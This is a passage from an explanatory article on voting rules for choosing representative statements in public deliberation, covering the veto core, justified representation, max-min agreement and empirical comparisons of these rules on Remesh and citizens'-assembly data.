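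The options can also carry unequal weights. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) uses a general version in which the designer assigns a weight to each voter and each option. In an invented example, 60 people rank three options A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. With equal weights, the 40 can block A if they prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to it, and they prefer two of the three. Only B survives, which is everyone's first or second choice. If each option's weight is instead its share of first choices, A has 60 per cent, B has 40 and C has none. The 40 can no longer block A, but the 60 can block B, so the majority's favourite, A, wins.

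*k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a range of rules between these two, which weight each option by how many people rank it in their top few places. Counting more places protects minorities better and gives majorities less power. A designer may therefore have to choose the number of places instead of the number of groups.

### A list in which each large group has a statement

Organisers often publish several statements, so they can include different statements for different people. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to this case. A better-known condition, *justified representation*, uses approvals, which makes it easier to apply to votes like those in Polis. If *n* people vote and the list has room for *L* statements, any group of at least *n* ÷ *L* people who all approve of the same statement can claim a place. The list satisfies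 the condition if every such group has at least one member who approves of a statement on the list.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* shows how this differs from max-min agreement, using an example with six people, three red and three blue, and room for three comments. The three comments with the highest max-min agreement all have the same two supporters, one red and one blue, so the other four people get nothing they approve of. The other two reds have a comment they both approve of, and so do the other two blues. Each pair is a third of the six people, which is enough to claim one of the three places. Replacing two of the original three comments with the ones these pairs support gives everyone a comment they approve of.

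The standard way to build such a list is to repeatedly add the comment that the largest number of unrepresented people approve of, until no unrepresented group is large enough to claim a place. Any score can then be used to fill the remaining places. The paper tested this on ten questions about campus protests from two dialogues on the consultation platform Remesh, each with about 300 participants. The lists had eight comments, and a model had predicted the missing votes.

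| Score used to rank comments | People with nothing they approve of | The same, with justified representation | Total score without the condition ÷ with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| A classifier that looks for respectful, reasoned text | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

For max-min agreement, the condition reduced the total score by about 6 per cent, compared with a worst possible reduction of seven-eighths. The reduction was small partly because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the condition, which left at least six places free.

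That also shows how weak the condition is. A group counts as represented if a single member approves of a selected statement, so one statement that everyone approves of satisfies the condition, whatever else is on the list. In *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) study a stricter version, in which every member of each qualifying group must approve of something selected. No rule can always achieve this. For example, with 12 people and three places, four different statements may each have the four supporters needed to claim a place. But in real votes, from experiments at French elections and from the US Supreme Court, a selection that met the stricter condition often existed.

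The length of the list now partly replaces *K* in deciding which groups count. Bloc Q, with 20 people in 100, can claim a place on a list of five statements but not on a list of four. At least participants can easily see and understand this choice, unlike a clustering setting. When the list has only one place, the condition protects no group smaller than the whole population.

### Six questions, several selection rules

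Hafid and colleagues compared selection rules on six questions from the same protest dialogues, with 105 to 307 participants per question. They called two of the questions controversial because, when five opinions were chosen at random, more than 20 per cent of participants approved of none of them. On the other four questions, fewer than 5 per cent approved of none.

They compared rules that picked the most approved opinions, those with the highest minimum agreement across political leanings, the most varied ones, or a list meant to satisfy justified representation. They tried a balanced version of the last rule, which assigns an equal number of people to each selected opinion, and a new rule of their own that also avoids near-duplicates. Balance matters because ordinary justified representation allows a third of the people to get two of three places.

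No rule did best on every measure. The new rule usually left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had only two or three opinions. On the controversial questions, choosing the most approved opinions represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Max-min agreement did better but usually trailed the rules based on justified representation. On somewhat longer lists, choosing opinions for variety could represent more people than either ordinary or balanced justified representation.

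Max-min agreement was best at finding an opinion that every political group accepted, which is what it maximises. The lists based on justified representation did about as well on this measure as the most approved opinions. To measure this, Hafid and colleagues had to reintroduce political groups, which justified representation does not use.

They repeated the comparison on 174 groups of five people from a British virtual citizens' assembly, where everyone had voted on every opinion in their group. The representation results were similar, so they do not seem to depend on predicted votes. The public data did not include political leanings, so they could not measure max-min agreement in this second test. Selecting from five opinions is also far easier than selecting from 300.

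### When a small group's consent is the point

A representative list can consist entirely of statements that are each supported by one part of the population and rejected by the rest. Such a list suits a report on what people think, or the top of a comment section, but it does not help a town that must either close its high street or leave it open, or a platform that can attach only one note to a post.

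The veto core returns a single answer, but it removes the protection that small groups get from equal treatment. When the town requires 60 per cent approval in every group, nine of its 20 shopkeepers can block the closure. If the town instead applies the veto core to four possible plans, even all 20 shopkeepers together cannot block any of them.

Whether this is a loss depends on where the groups came from. If clustering software produced a group of 20 that would have disappeared at a different *K*, there is little reason to give nine of its members a veto over the other 80 people. A rule that ties power to the number of people is easier to defend in that case, and it protects large minorities that the software failed to find.

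The case for naming groups is strongest when the purpose is to get their consent. A joint statement by Israelis and Palestinians is not joint if one side rejects it, however few people from that side took part. Under the veto core, a side's power would depend on how many of its members took part.

Weighting the voters could correct for turnout. If each of three sides had a third of the total weight, any side could block the option it ranked last out of four, because a third is more than a quarter. But the organisers would have to name the sides to set the weights, and more than three-quarters of a side would have to rank the option last to block it. If 70 per cent did, they would hold only 23 per cent of the total weight, which is too little. A 60 per cent approval threshold within each side would stop an option that 70 per cent of one side rejected.

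Organisers can also combine the two approaches. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* points out that named groups can still enter through the score, as they did in the Remesh test. The condition then secures places for large like-minded groups that nobody named, and max-min agreement across the named groups fills the rest. This produces a better list, but organisers who need one text that every side will sign still have to check how much approval it has within each side.
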